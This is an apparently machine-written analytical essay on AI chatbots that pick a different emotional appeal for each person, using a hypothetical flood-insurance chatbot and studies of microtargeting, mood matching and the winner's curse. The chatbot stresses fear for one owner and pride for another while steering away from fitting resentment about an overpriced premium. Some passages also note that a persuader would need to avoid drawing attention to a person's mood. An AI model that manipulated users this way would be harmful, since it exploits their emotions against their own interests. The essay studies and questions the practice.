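# Personalized selection of emotional appeals by AI persuaders

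## What it means to choose an emotion for each person

An emotional appeal is a message that uses a feeling, such as fear of an illness or pride in having voted, to try to move someone to a belief or an action. Most important decisions give people reasons to feel several emotions, so the persuader has to choose which one to appeal to. Personalized selection of emotional appeals means making that choice separately for each recipient, based on what the persuader knows or guesses about them. In Plato's *Phaedrus* (Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation), Socrates wants the trained speaker to learn which kinds of people are persuaded by which kinds of speech, and then to recognize those kinds of people when he meets them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to bodily signals, points out that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have made it cheap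 to tailor messages to individuals on a large scale.

In a hypothetical case, Ana and Ben own similar houses on the same flood plain, and each asks an insurer's chatbot about flood cover. Both have good reason to fear a flood, because the river has overflowed before. Both could take pride in protecting their families, and both could resent the premium, which is higher than the risk justifies. The chatbot gives them the same figures for the risk, the cover and the price, including by how much the premium exceeds that level. It doesn't bring up resentment with either of them. Instead, it appeals to Ana's fear by dwelling on water rising through the ground floor at night, and to Ben's pride by dwelling on being the parent who made sure the family would have a home to come back to.

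### When an emotion fits

Philosophers call an emotion *fitting* when its object merits it. Mason, in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, gives the examples of admiration for the admirable and shame at the shameful; fear of a river that really may flood the house is another. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson have long insisted that whether an emotion fits is a separate question from whether it is morally right to feel. Olson (2023), in *Rational Sentimentalism*, a review of their book of the same name, illustrates this with a racist joke. Amusement may fit the joke, because it is funny, even though there are moral reasons not to be amused. D'Arms and Jacobson call it the moralistic fallacy to conclude that an emotion does not fit because it would be wrong to feel. An emotion can also be useful without being fitting. Mason imagines a demon who will torture you unless you admire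 something worthless, in which case admiring it would be prudent but the admiration would not fit.

Ben's resentment of the insurer's prices, for example, may do him no good if no other insurer will cover his street. It is still fitting because the price is unfair, and a chatbot that ignores it misses something real about his situation.

*Unfitting Absent Emotion* (Fritz, 2023) explains D'Arms and Jacobson's metaphor that an emotion can fail to fit by its shape or its size. Fear of a harmless spider has the wrong shape because it is the wrong kind of response. Manic glee at a lollipop has the wrong size because it is too strong. Fear of a flood can therefore be the right kind of response but still be too strong.

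There is dispute over how to judge whether an emotion is too strong. On one view only accuracy counts, so Ana's fear is too strong only if it makes the flood seem likelier or worse than it is. Mason argues that accuracy is not enough, using the example of Tony, whose fear correctly presents a danger as mild but fixes his whole attention on it and drives him hard to escape. Mason holds that this fear is still out of proportion. If Mason is right, a chatbot could choose a fitting emotion for Ana and give her accurate odds, yet still inflate her fear beyond what the river merits just by keeping her attention on the water.

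Whether an emotion fits also depends on whether we judge it against the facts or against the person's evidence, a distinction Fritz draws. An owner who has never learned that the price exceeds the risk has no grounds for resentment on the evidence they have, so a persuader could prevent the resentment by withholding the comparison. Ana and Ben's chatbot instead states the comparison to both of them in the same words, then emphasizes other points.

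Olson complains that D'Arms and Jacobson do not make clear what fittingness is or how anyone could know which things merit which emotions. An experimenter can mostly avoid this problem by picking cases like the flood plain, where few people would deny that the feelings fit. People would not agree so widely about whether anger at a political opponent fits.

### Selective salience

Stressing an emotion means making the grounds for it stand out. In *Framing*, an article on how texts present their subjects, Entman (1993) defines salience as making a piece of information "more noticeable, meaningful, or memorable to audiences", and adds that what a frame omits may guide an audience as much as what it includes. *Selective salience* means drawing attention to some fitting emotions and leaving out others that are also fitting.

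The information need not change. Whiteley (2019), in *Salience Perspectives*, imagines two newspaper articles that offer the same information under different headlines, and argues that this difference can have large effects on what readers believe. Entman's example is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease that threatens to kill 600 people. When participants were told that a programme would save 200 of them, 72 percent chose it over a gamble, compared with 22 percent when they were told, equivalently, that 400 would die.

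Nobody can avoid leaving out some fitting emotions, so doing so is not in itself a trick. Fritz observes that a driver listening to the news could feel anger at an unjust policy, delight at the warm weather and disgust at a dead animal on the road within a few seconds, but will in practice feel only some of this. Any message about flood insurance, even from a friend, leaves out some feeling that the facts would justify. The friend and the insurer differ in how they choose. A friend might well mention the unfair price because resentment would lead Ana to look for a cheaper policy, and the insurer avoids dwelling on it for the same reason.

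Emotions also steer attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone afraid of a bear, who attends only to what matters for escape. Fear could affect Ana in a similar but milder way, so that she gives the price less weight even though it is on the screen.

### What makes the selection personal

According to Entman, a frame has a common effect on large parts of an audience, though probably not on everyone. A person's existing beliefs can make a passing remark stand out or a repeated point easy to miss. With *personal selection*, a persuader tries to exploit those differences by choosing which fitting emotion to stress for each person.

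In the flood case, the insurer personalizes its appeal by targeting Ana's fear and Ben's pride. Its silence about resentment is selective but not personal, because it has the same motive for silence with every customer and would leave resentment out of a printed leaflet too. The insurer could also treat the two owners differently without choosing different emotions for them.

| What the insurer varies | Ana | Ben |
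|---|---|---|
| Emotion (personal selection) | Fear of a flood | Pride in protecting the family |
| Intensity | Fear, in vivid detail | Fear, in one mild sentence |
| Facts | Fear, with the depth of the last flood | Fear, with the cost of repairs |
| Tone | Fear, in chatty language | Fear, in formal language |
| Recipients only | The standard fear message | No message |

A working chatbot would probably change several of these at once. A language model asked to make a frightening message proud instead may drop the depth of the last flood and add a line about the children, and any difference in sales could then come from the facts. Tone can also affect people without changing their decisions. *Sensed but Not Told* cites experiments in which researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality in conversations about giving to charity. People's trust and empathy changed,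 but their donations did not change consistently.

Choosing an emotion for someone also means choosing its object, because the same emotion can be about different things. Dillard and Nabi (2006), in *The Persuasive Influence of Emotion in Cancer Prevention and Detection Messages*, note that fear of having cancer may send people to a screening, while fear of the screening itself may keep them away. To sell Ana a policy, the chatbot needs to make her fear the river, because fear that the insurer will refuse to pay would stop her from buying.

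### Tailoring, targeting and traits

Researchers study such choices under several names. *Tailoring*, a term common in health communication, means changing a message to suit what the sender knows about its recipient. *A Multimedia Interactive Education System for Prostate Cancer Patients* describes a proposal to reserve "tailored" for messages that address an individual's characteristics and "targeted" for messages aimed at a subgroup. By that rule, a leaflet for everyone on the flood plain is targeted, and the chatbot's conversation with Ana is tailored.

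Researchers also define personalization differently, as *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies* explains. Some include telling people that a message is for them, by using their name or a phrase such as "especially designed for you", while others mean supplying content that suits them. Choosing an emotion is a choice about content, so the chatbot can do it without giving Ana any sign that it has adapted to her.

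Campaigners and advertisers use the term *microtargeting* for sending different messages to small groups or individuals based on data about them. When the data concern psychological traits such as personality or values, the practice is called *psychographic targeting*. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, for example, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) studied political ads that match the viewer's personality. Psychologists usually describe personality by the *Big Five* traits: openness to new experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, and neuroticism (a tendency to feel anxiety and other unpleasant emotions).

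A *trait* is a lasting disposition, whereas a *state* is how a person feels at the moment. Ordinary speech blurs the two. Mason points out that "Beth feels guilty about hurting Sue" can mean that Beth feels guilty right now, or that she tends to feel guilty whenever she thinks of Sue. A high neuroticism score suggests that Ana worries easily, but it cannot show whether she is frightened tonight, with the river rising, or whether fear would make her buy. The bodily signals in *Sensed but Not Told* come closer to showing her state. Most experiments on personalized persuasion work from personality, values or demographics, and inferring from these which emotion will move a particular person is a further step that needs its own testing.

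### The claim as five premises

The claim under test is that choosing the emotion for each person persuades better than sending everyone the same appeal, and is harder to notice. It needs five premises:

1. People differ in which fitting emotion moves them.
2. An AI system can tell which emotion moves a given person.
3. The system can evoke that emotion in that person.
4. Choosing per person beats the *best common appeal*, the single appeal with the highest average effect when everyone receives it.
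5. The person is less likely to notice the omission of the other fitting emotions.

Even if people differ a great deal, the system could guess wrong about them, or guess right and fail to produce the intended feeling. Dillard and Nabi report that about a third of the public service announcements in an earlier study did not arouse fear, though all were designed to, and that all but one of 31 fear appeals about AIDS changed more than one emotion. They also showed people an anti-smoking spot in which a dying tobacco lobbyist admits to lying. It aroused more sadness (1.40 on a scale from 0 to 4) than anger (1.10) or fear (1.04).

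Their explanation comes from appraisal theory, which holds that emotions arise from how people judge a situation against their own goals. A judgment of danger produces fear, one of loss produces sadness and one of offence produces anger. Ana may see danger in the chatbot's description of a flooded ground floor, while a neighbour who has already lost a house to the river may see mainly loss.

A persuader that is good at reading people and moving them may still achieve little *personalization gain*, the extra effect of choosing an appeal for each person instead of sending everyone the one that works best overall. If fear works best on nearly every owner, an insurer that uses fear on all of them loses very little by not personalizing, and that loss can be calculated.

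The premise about noticing also needs a comparison, because an appeal sent to everyone leaves emotions out too. A leaflet that frightens every owner omits pride and resentment. The premise requires Ana to overlook the omission more often when the chatbot has picked fear for her than when everyone gets the same fear appeal. That is plausible, since a message about something already on her mind gives her little reason to ask what else it might have raised, but the argument so far hasn't shown that it is true. Even if she did overlook the omission more often, we would need a theory of manipulation to decide whether the chatbot had wronged her.

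### What direct evidence would need

A direct test would keep the facts the same, vary the emotion, and compare the appeals the system chooses for each person with the single appeal that works best overall. For flood insurance, researchers could write a fear version, a pride version, and perhaps others, with the same figures and similar length and tone. They would measure what each version makes people feel, because a message designed as a fear appeal may not frighten anyone. They would then test the versions on a large sample to find which sells the most cover on average. A fresh group of owners would be randomly assigned to receive that best-selling version, the version the system picks for them, a randomly picked version, or only the facts. The personalization gain is the difference in sales between owners who receive the system's picks and those who receive the best-selling version. To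 test what owners notice, the researchers would ask all of them afterwards what the message had left out and compare the answers across the groups.

An experiment on political advertising by Ben Tappin and colleagues, described in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, is close to this design. In the first phase, more than 23,000 people either watched one of many video ads about a policy or read basic information about it. In the second, more than 5,000 people were randomly assigned to receive that basic information, the best-performing ad from the first phase, a random ad, or an ad that a machine-learning model selected for them. The model learned from the first phase's results and used one to four of each person's characteristics, such as ideology, age and moral values. The experiment makes the right comparison, between personalized ads and the best common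 appeal, but it does not isolate emotion because the ads' other content also varied.

Personalization looks more effective when it is compared with a weaker alternative. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared personalized, generic and falsely personalized charity appeals. The personalized appeals were *matched messages*, written for the recipient's own profile, and the falsely personalized ones were *mismatched messages*, written for a different profile. The mismatched messages did worst in both of the paper's studies, but the matched messages raised more money than the generic ones in only one. If the researchers had left out the generic appeals, personalization would have looked successful in both studies, even though in one of them its whole advantage may have come from the harm done by mismatched messages.

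Generic messages are a fairer comparison, but some are much stronger than others. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, the "best message" was one that the language model GPT-4 wrote without data about its audience. This is a sensible benchmark for the value of the data, though it might not be the most persuasive generic message if several were tested. In health communication, *The State of Digital Interventions for Demand Generation* found that numerous studies assumed the benefits of tailoring when they designed their programmes, and that very few measured what it added. One trial that did measure this, among subscribers to a text-message service in Zambia, tailored messages about circumcision to each man's existing level of intention to have the procedure. Uptake was no higher among those men than among men who received untailored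 messages or men in the control group.

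## How much choosing per person can gain

An insurer that uses fear to persuade every owner loses more the more owners there are who would respond better to a different appeal, and the larger the difference in their response.

Let t(e, x) be the effect of appeal e on person x, meaning how much further the appeal moves that person towards buying than the facts alone would. The personalization gain is then:

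*(the average, over everyone, of each person's largest t) − (the largest average t of any single appeal)*

A persuader with perfect knowledge would achieve the average on the left. The best common appeal achieves the figure on the right.

Medical statisticians use the same quantity. In *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed using trial summary statistics alone?*, Galanter, Carone and colleagues (2022) compare giving each patient whichever of two treatments would suit them better with giving everyone the treatment that works better on average. The gain from the first option is the most that any real rule for choosing treatments can add on average, because doctors can only go by what they observe about a patient.

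The maximum gain from choosing per person can be zero even when people differ a great deal. Suppose fear moves one owner by 10 points and pride moves him by 8, while fear moves his neighbour by 1 point and pride by half a point. Fear works best on both, so choosing separately for each gives the same average effect, 5.5 points, as using fear on both. The same is true of any population in which one emotion works best for everyone. Galanter and colleagues make this point about patients, whose responses to a treatment can vary even when the perfect rule is to treat all of them.

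### An example with two kinds of owner

Now suppose that half the owners on the flood plain respond like Ana and half like Ben, with these invented effects:

| | Fear | Pride |
|---|---|---|
| Owners like Ana | 6 | 2 |
| Owners like Ben | 3 | 5 |
| Average | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Fear is the best common appeal, averaging 4.5 points. A chatbot that sends fear to every Ana and pride to every Ben averages 5.5, so the personalization gain is 1 point. The Anas get fear either way, so the whole gain comes from the Bens, who are half the owners and do 2 points better with pride.

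The chatbot's advantage grows as the alternative gets weaker:

| Alternative to perfect matching | Average effect | Advantage of perfect matching |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong emotion for each owner | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| A random emotion for each owner | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Fear for everyone | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| The facts alone | 0 | 5.5 |

Matched messages can outperform mismatched ones even when personalization gains nothing. The two neighbours who both respond best to fear average 5.5 points when they get a fear appeal and 4.25 when they get a pride appeal, but the insurer has no reason to send them different appeals.

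A random message is a more natural baseline, and *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) used it in an experiment during the 2020 US presidential election. Some participants saw one of five anti-Biden ads at random, and their answers trained a model to choose ads for others. If one of the five had been best for everyone, a good model would have sent that ad to everyone and beaten the random choice without personalizing anything.

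Statisticians also choose different baselines. *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* (2024) compares an individualized rule with treating the same proportion of people at random, and contrasts this with measures that use treating everyone as the baseline. In the flood plain example, perfect matching sends pride to half the owners. Sending pride to a random half averages 4.0 points, so the benefit of matching by the paper's measure is 1.5 points rather than 1.0.

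Pooling many experiments doesn't correct for weak baselines. *How persuasive is personalized advertising?* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025) combined 53 experiments on personalized ads, but an advantage over a generic ad is a personalization gain only if the generic ad was the strongest one the advertiser could have sent to everyone. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* at least allows two of the comparisons, because it tested messages written for the right profile against both messages written for a wrong profile and untargeted messages.

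### When the persuader has to guess

Perfect matching assumes that the chatbot knows every owner's type. Suppose it instead guesses right with probability *a*, whichever type the owner is, and always acts on its guess. Its average effect is then 5.5*a* + 2.5(1 − *a*). At 80 percent accuracy the average is 4.9 points, only 0.4 better than using fear for everyone, so guessing wrong for one owner in five loses more than half the gain. At two-thirds accuracy there is no gain. At 60 percent the average is 4.3 points, which is better than choosing by coin toss, but the insurer would sell more by ignoring the profiles and using fear for everyone.

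A better chatbot would send the fear appeal by default and switch to pride only when it estimates the chance that it is talking to a Ben at more than two-thirds, because switching loses 4 points with an Ana and gains only 2 with a Ben. If its estimates are well calibrated, this chatbot will do at least as well on average as one that sends fear to everyone. With poor information, it will hardly ever switch.

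The gain also depends on which people the chatbot misreads, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. A chatbot that recognizes every Ana but misreads two Bens in five is right 80 percent of the time and gains 0.6 points. If it instead recognizes every Ben but misreads two Anas in five, its accuracy is the same, but it gains only 0.2 points.

The two-thirds threshold applies only to these invented numbers, and it rises as the best common appeal gets stronger. If fear moved the Bens by 4 points instead of 3, the chatbot would need to be right 80 percent of the time to match the best common appeal. The example does not show how accurate real systems are.

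A persuader often knows only a trait that correlates with the right emotion. Galanter and colleagues split the gain into the part available from one known trait and the part that requires all the other relevant information about a person. Suppose half the owners are parents, 70 percent of the parents respond like Ben, and 70 percent of the others respond like Ana. Among parents, pride then averages 4.1 points and fear 3.9. Among the others, fear averages 5.1 and pride 2.9. An insurer that chooses by parenthood alone averages 4.6, which is 0.1 more than it would get by using fear for everyone. Choosing this way picks the right emotion for 70 percent of owners but captures only a tenth of the possible gain.

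### Why estimates of the gain come out too high

In the example we know both effects for every owner, but in real life nobody can observe both. Once Ana has read the fear message, researchers can't find out how the pride message would have affected her that evening. They have to compare groups instead, and the same group averages can result from many different combinations of individual effects.

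Suppose 12 percent of owners buy after a fear message and 9 percent of a similar group buy after a pride message. If everyone who would buy after pride would also buy after fear, choosing a message for each person gains nothing over sending everyone the fear message. If no one would buy after both, perfect selection would sell to 21 percent, a gain of 9 percentage points. Galanter and colleagues show that with a yes-or-no outcome like this, the averages can never rule out a gain of zero. Researchers can learn more by measuring effects separately for parents and others, or by any other trait they record, but this shows them only the gain from choosing messages by those traits.

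Even that part is easy to overestimate, because picking the highest of several noisy estimates tends to select one that is too high, a bias called the *winner's curse*. Suppose fear and pride both truly move people by 4 points, and each estimate is equally likely to be 3 or 5, independently of the other. At least one will be 5 three times out of four, so the higher estimate averages 4.5, half a point above the true effect. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, derive the bias from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the highest of several unbiased estimates is, on average, at least as high as the highest true value.

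Zrnic and Fithian (2024) note in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that the curse also arises when researchers look for the demographic group that benefits most from a treatment. It is especially troublesome for personalization, which picks a winner in every group. Suppose there are many small groups of owners, and fear and pride are still worth exactly 4 points each in all of them. The appeal that looks better in each group will seem to be worth 4.5 points on average. When the groups are pooled, the errors mostly cancel out, so the estimate for the best common appeal is close to its true value of 4. The researchers would then report a personalization gain of about half a point when the true gain is zero.

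To correct this, researchers can choose the appeals using one set of people and measure the effects on another. If pride looked effective among retired owners only by chance in the first sample, that luck won't carry over to the second, so the false gain disappears on average.

Testing on new people doesn't help if the researchers picked the wrong benchmark, however. Suppose a small pretest on the Anas and Bens had wrongly made pride look like the best common appeal. The researchers would correctly measure pride at 3.5 points in a new sample, but perfect matching would seem to gain 2 points instead of 1. Berman and colleagues call the loss from choosing an option that isn't the best *regret*. Here, it is the 1 point lost by sending everyone pride instead of fear. The pretest therefore has to be large enough to find the strongest common appeal.

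The researchers also have to measure what the fresh people actually do, because predictions alone can show a gain where none exists. This can happen when researchers train a model to predict how everyone would respond to every appeal, choose the appeal with the best prediction for each person, and add up those same predictions. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found this kind of evaluation in all but two of 55 papers from the journal *Management Science*. To test it, they simulated matching refugees to cities under conditions where no method could beat random assignment. The evaluation still showed employment gains of around 60 percent.

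Checking the choices with a second model trained on separate data doesn't reliably solve this, because that model's predictions can be systematically wrong too. For example, such models often pull their estimates towards zero where data are scarce, and a system that picks the highest predictions can exploit those errors.

Bastani and colleagues recommend testing the system on people from a randomized experiment whose data were not used to train it. Researchers count only the people who happened to receive the option the system would have chosen for them, and weight their results by how likely that was. This avoids the bias but wastes data, since with ten equally likely ads only about one person in ten counts. A method of this kind can also confirm real gains, as it did for one refugee-matching system after Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism with its developers.

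### A test with political ads

*Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports a two-phase ad experiment. The second phase measured the opinions of new participants, so luck in the first phase could not inflate the second phase's results. The ads supported the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill backed by President Biden, or opposed a universal basic income.

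According to MIT News, ads chosen based on one characteristic, such as party, were 70 percent more effective than the single ad researchers expected to work best on everyone. That is a big advantage over a demanding benchmark. In the flood example, even perfect matching adds only 22 percent. But the 70 percent is a relative gain, so the actual change in people's opinions could still be small.

The advantage also depended on the issue. On immigration, targeted ads were more than twice as persuasive as the single best ad, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Since the average advantage was 70 percent, targeting must have gained considerably less on basic income. Perhaps one ad was best, or close to best, for most people on basic income, while different groups needed different arguments on immigration.

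In a second study, the researchers used targeting to choose which issue each person saw an ad about. They found no evidence that this worked better than showing everyone the same well-tested ad, though it clearly outperformed a campaign with no testing or targeting. If they had compared targeting only with the untested campaign, it would have been credited with gains that testing alone could achieve. The first study is more relevant here because its ads on each policy all promoted the same opinion, just as the fear and pride messages are both meant to sell flood cover.

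Targeting on several characteristics was no more effective than targeting on one, and Gilbert + Tobin report that the advantage was largest with just one. A second trait is useful only if it changes which ad is best. Older people might be harder to persuade than younger ones, for instance, but if the same ad works best on Democrats of all ages, knowing a Democrat's age doesn't help in choosing the ad.

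Extra traits can even make the choice of ad worse, because they divide the data into smaller groups. If 500 people watched an ad, splitting them evenly by party leaves 250 in each group, while splitting them by four two-way traits leaves about 31 in each of 16 groups. With so few people, a model can easily select an ad that did well only by chance. Machine-learning models reduce this problem by pooling information from similar groups, but they don't remove it. Either explanation, or both, could account for the result. If small groups were the main problem, a much larger pretest might make several traits worth using.

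Other work suggests that the gain is often modest. *What's at stake in political messaging?* (Hewitt, 2022), a doctoral thesis by one of Tappin's co-authors, found that one message may be many times more effective than another with the same goal. Theories of tailoring predict differences between subgroups, but these did not appear reliably across issues. When one message is much stronger than the rest, a campaign can gain a lot by finding it, and a weaker message would probably work better on only a few people.

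A climate policy study described on the LSE Impact Blog (2025) is closer to selective salience. It concluded that campaigns can shift attitudes with broad appeals to the majority, without hiding or emphasizing different aspects of a policy for different people.

*Quantifying the persuasive impact of ad-targeting* (Tappin, 2024), a talk on work in progress, drew on hundreds of experiments with ads from real American campaigns. Tappin and his colleagues measured how the ads' effects differed between subgroups, then simulated how much campaigns could gain by targeting those subgroups. They found that the gain was likely to be small, and perhaps negligible given how campaigns currently operate. The winner's curse would tend to inflate the simulated gain, so it is unlikely to explain the small result. The simulation could still miss differences between individuals within the same subgroup.

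A business may find such differences more easily than a campaign can. David Rand, another of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that a company selling products can see whether each person bought, and can keep using that information to improve its targeting. Campaigns have much more trouble finding out what voters think or how they voted. An insurer's chatbot could learn from every conversation, and over time it might collect far more data than any survey. But it would need to keep choosing the emotional appeal at random for some owners, because if it only tried fear on people like Ana, it would have no data on how they respond to pride.

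## Whether people differ in which emotion moves them

Choosing an emotion for each person can only help if different emotions work best on different people. Researchers often find that people respond differently to emotional messages, but these differences take several forms. Some people may react more strongly than others to every emotional appeal. Some may respond to feeling and others to argument. Fear may move one person most, while pride moves another. The table illustrates each difference with two owners on the flood plain, using invented numbers for how far each message moves them towards buying.

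| What differs | First owner | Second owner | Insurer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of reaction to emotion | Fear 8, pride 6, argument 3 | Fear 4, pride 3, argument 3 | Fear for both |
| Response to feeling or argument | Fear 6, pride 5, argument 2 | Fear 2, pride 1, argument 5 | Fear for the first, argument for the second |
| Which emotion works best | Fear 6, pride 2, argument 1 | Fear 3, pride 5, argument 1 | Fear for the first, pride for the second |

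If owners differ only in how strongly they react to emotion, an insurer that can contact only some of them might start with the most responsive, but it would have no reason to vary the emotion. If some owners respond better to emotion and others to argument, the insurer has to decide when to use emotion, but it can still use fear each time. Only a difference in which emotion works best directly supports choosing the emotion for each person.

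Many of the traits psychologists measure don't capture which emotion moves a person. *Need for affect*, for example, is a questionnaire score for how much someone seeks out or avoids situations that stir their feelings. An insurer might infer from Ana's high score that an emotional message suits her better than a dry one, but not whether the message should frighten her or make her proud.

*Persuasion and the structure of affect* (2001) measured people's sensitivity to threat and punishment with behavioural inhibition scales, and their attraction to reward with behavioural approach scales. Inhibition scores predicted how much negative emotion messages aroused, and approach scores were associated with positive emotion. But the negative emotions differed from one another in how they related to a message's perceived effectiveness, and so did the positive ones. An insurer that knew Ana's inhibition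 score could therefore expect a message about flooding to upset her, but would not know whether she would feel fear, which might sell a policy, or resentment, which might not.

People may not differ much in how strongly they respond. Jacobs-Harukawa quotes earlier research that found a political ad's effectiveness "does not vary greatly from person to person". That would leave little to gain from any kind of targeting. However, such findings can miss differences within groups, and ads vary in much more than emotion.

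### Feeling or argument

*Personality and susceptibility to political microtargeting* (2024) tested whether some people respond better to emotional appeals and others to argument. The 280 participants saw either a rational or an emotional political ad. The researchers also placed them on the thinking-to-feeling scale from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular personality questionnaire, once with a self-report survey and once with a machine-learning system.

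Ads were more persuasive when they matched people's personalities as measured by the survey. People found matching ads more relevant to them, which statistically accounted for the effect. The researchers found no significant effect when they used the machine-learning scores instead. The system may have misjudged people's personalities. If so, the machine-learning result is weak evidence about whether people differ, and the survey result is better evidence.

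Even so, the survey result supports only choosing between emotion and argument. Ana and Ben could both be "feeling" types who prefer an emotional ad to a list of figures, and fear could still be the best emotion for both.

### Sad and angry audiences

Better evidence that different emotions suit different people comes from experiments on temporary states. *Discrete Emotions and Persuasion* (DeSteno, Petty and colleagues, 2004) compared sadness with anger, two unpleasant emotions that people feel about different things. Richard Petty later described the experiment in a review with Pablo Briñol.

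*Emotion and persuasion* (Petty and Briñol, 2015) describes a study in which researchers first put participants into a sad or an angry state, then gave them arguments for a new policy. The arguments described either sad or angering consequences of not adopting it. A town campaigning for a flood-defence tax could similarly write two leaflets for the same tax. The sad one might describe an elderly couple losing the house where they raised their children, and the angering one might describe developers who ignored the flood maps and kept the profits.

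The arguments were more persuasive when the consequences matched the participant's emotion. But personal selection is worthwhile only if sad people respond more to the sad version and angry people respond more to the angering one. An overall advantage for matching doesn't guarantee this, because one version could still work better on both groups.

The proposed mechanism is that a mood makes events that evoke the same emotion seem more likely. An angry person would then think the angering consequences more likely, and so see more reason to adopt the policy that would prevent them. Participants' estimates of the consequences' likelihood statistically accounted for the matching effect, but this is weaker evidence than a direct test, because people who already liked the policy might have raised their estimates to justify their opinion. *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood* (DeSteno,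 Petty and colleagues, 2000) had earlier shown in four studies that mood's effect on perceived likelihood depends on the specific emotion, not only on whether the mood is good or bad.

If the mechanism is right, matching may leave people with an inaccurate picture. Suppose Ana is angry after an argument with a colleague, and the town sends her the leaflet about the developers. Her anger makes misconduct by the developers seem more likely to her, though it is no evidence about what they will do. Even if every sentence in the leaflet is true and anger at the developers is fitting, she might end up angrier than her evidence supports.

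The matching effect appeared only in people with a high *need for cognition*, a tendency to think carefully. This makes sense if mood works by influencing what people think about the arguments, since it would then have little effect on someone who hardly thinks about them. Petty and Briñol argue that when people think very little, a feeling acts as a simple cue, leading them to like whatever is in front of them if they feel good and dislike it if they feel bad. An angry resident who only glances at the leaflet might then turn against the tax whichever version it is. A persuader using this kind of matching would need to know how carefully someone was reading as well as how they felt.

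An AI persuader might also need to avoid drawing attention to a person's mood. Petty and Briñol note that people who suspect their emotions are biasing them sometimes correct for it by moving their judgments in the opposite direction.

Part of the advantage of matching could also arise because a mismatched mood makes a message less persuasive. A research grant described by Grantome proposed a similar experiment with an added group in a neutral mood. Comparing the same version of the message across moods would help show whether a matching mood strengthens it or a mismatched mood weakens it.

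### When matching the mood backfires

Other experiments confirm that a person's current emotion changes what appeals to them. In one that Petty and Briñol describe, people whom the researchers had made angry preferred a holiday resort advertised as full of activity, while those made sad preferred one advertised as relaxing. In another, pride made people more interested than contentment did in products that would enhance their image rather than comfort them. In these cases, the persuader matches a feature of the product to the person's mood, and the appeal need not stress that same emotion.

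It is much less clear that a message should match the recipient's mood. Petty and Briñol describe an experiment by Wegener, Petty and Klein on messages about the good results of adopting a policy or the bad results of rejecting it. A positive message might say that people who stop smoking live longer, and a negative one that people who keep smoking die early. Among careful thinkers, happiness made the positive message more persuasive than sadness did, and the negative message less persuasive.

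*Affect, Framing, and Persuasion* found the opposite pattern. Messages about losses persuaded people in a good mood more than messages about gains did, and the reverse was true for people in a bad mood. People in a good mood also gave higher estimates of the risk and lower estimates of the costs after reading about losses than after reading about gains. A second experiment got the same results when the researchers measured people's existing moods instead of creating them. This is closer to a chatbot's situation, since a chatbot usually has to work with the mood its user is already in.

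Matching an appeal to the emotion a reader already feels can also backfire with guilt and shame. *Emotional Compatibility and the Effectiveness of Antidrinking Messages* (Agrawal and Duhachek, 2010) reports five studies of warnings about binge drinking. Warnings about other people watching a drinker's behaviour evoked shame, while warnings about other people suffering from it evoked guilt. When readers already felt one of these emotions, a warning that evoked the same emotion worked less well, because they read it defensively.

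These results support the idea that the best appeal varies with how someone feels, but they don't provide a general rule for choosing it. If Ana already feels guilty about having left her family without flood insurance, a reminder of what a flood could do to them might persuade her to buy it, or it might make her close the chat. Even a system that read her mood perfectly would need evidence about which reaction to expect.

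Temporary states also limit how useful a stored profile can be. If one message works better when someone is sad and another when they are angry, the best message for that person could change from one day to the next. A lasting trait would be much more useful to a persuader, but only if it also determined which emotion worked.

### Introverts and extraverts

*Using a personality-profiling algorithm to investigate political microtargeting* (2022) reports two experiments on whether personality affects which political ads persuade people. An algorithm estimated how extraverted participants were from text they had written, and the researchers later showed them a political ad that either matched or did not match that estimate. The second experiment used emotionally charged ads. Overall, ads that matched people's personalities were more persuasive.

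DutchNews' *Micro-targeting can influence voting choice, UvA research project shows* (2020) describes two ads from this project, apparently from the emotional experiment. The researchers wrote both ads for the VVD, a right-wing Dutch party. The enthusiastic ad said that the country's security was better than ever and that the VVD would keep people fully protected. The gloomy ad said that security was at risk. Extraverts responded better to the enthusiastic ad and introverts to the gloomy one. The researchers had expected this because earlier work suggested that each group is more sensitive to that kind of message.

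Of the experiments on lasting traits discussed here, this one comes closest to the premise that people differ in which emotion moves them. Both ads appeal to emotion and ask for the same vote, but extraverts and introverts reportedly preferred different ones. Even if extraversion only predicts whether someone responds better to positive or negative appeals, it could help an insurer choose between appealing to pride and appealing to fear.

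One ad says the country's security is better than ever and the other says it is getting worse, so at most one of the two emotions, enthusiasm or alarm, can fit the facts. Introverts may simply have found the pessimistic claim more believable. The insurer would be doing the same thing if it told Ben that the river is safer than ever and Ana that it is about to burst its banks. To test selective salience, the researchers would have needed to give everyone the same account of the country's security and then stress either pride in what had improved or fear about what had not.

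Tom Dobber, one of the researchers, told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that microtargeting could not turn a VVD supporter into a voter for GroenLinks, a left-wing green party, but could be the final push towards a particular party.

Krotzek (2019), in *Inside the Voter's Mind*, tested all the Big Five traits in an online experiment with 199 Americans. After a personality questionnaire, each participant saw one of five Facebook-style ads for a fictional congressional candidate, each written for a different trait. For instance, the ad for neuroticism focused on threats and uncertainty, and the one for extraversion on rewards and social attention. Krotzek measured how well an ad matched a participant by the participant's score, from 1 to 5, on the trait the ad was written for.

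People with a better match felt more warmly towards the candidate. Going from the lowest possible match to the highest added about 15 points on a 0-to-100 scale, although the estimate was imprecise and only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). A better match had no significant effect on how likely people said they were to vote for him. None of the five ads showed a significant effect on its own, but these tests were weak because there were only about 40 people per ad.

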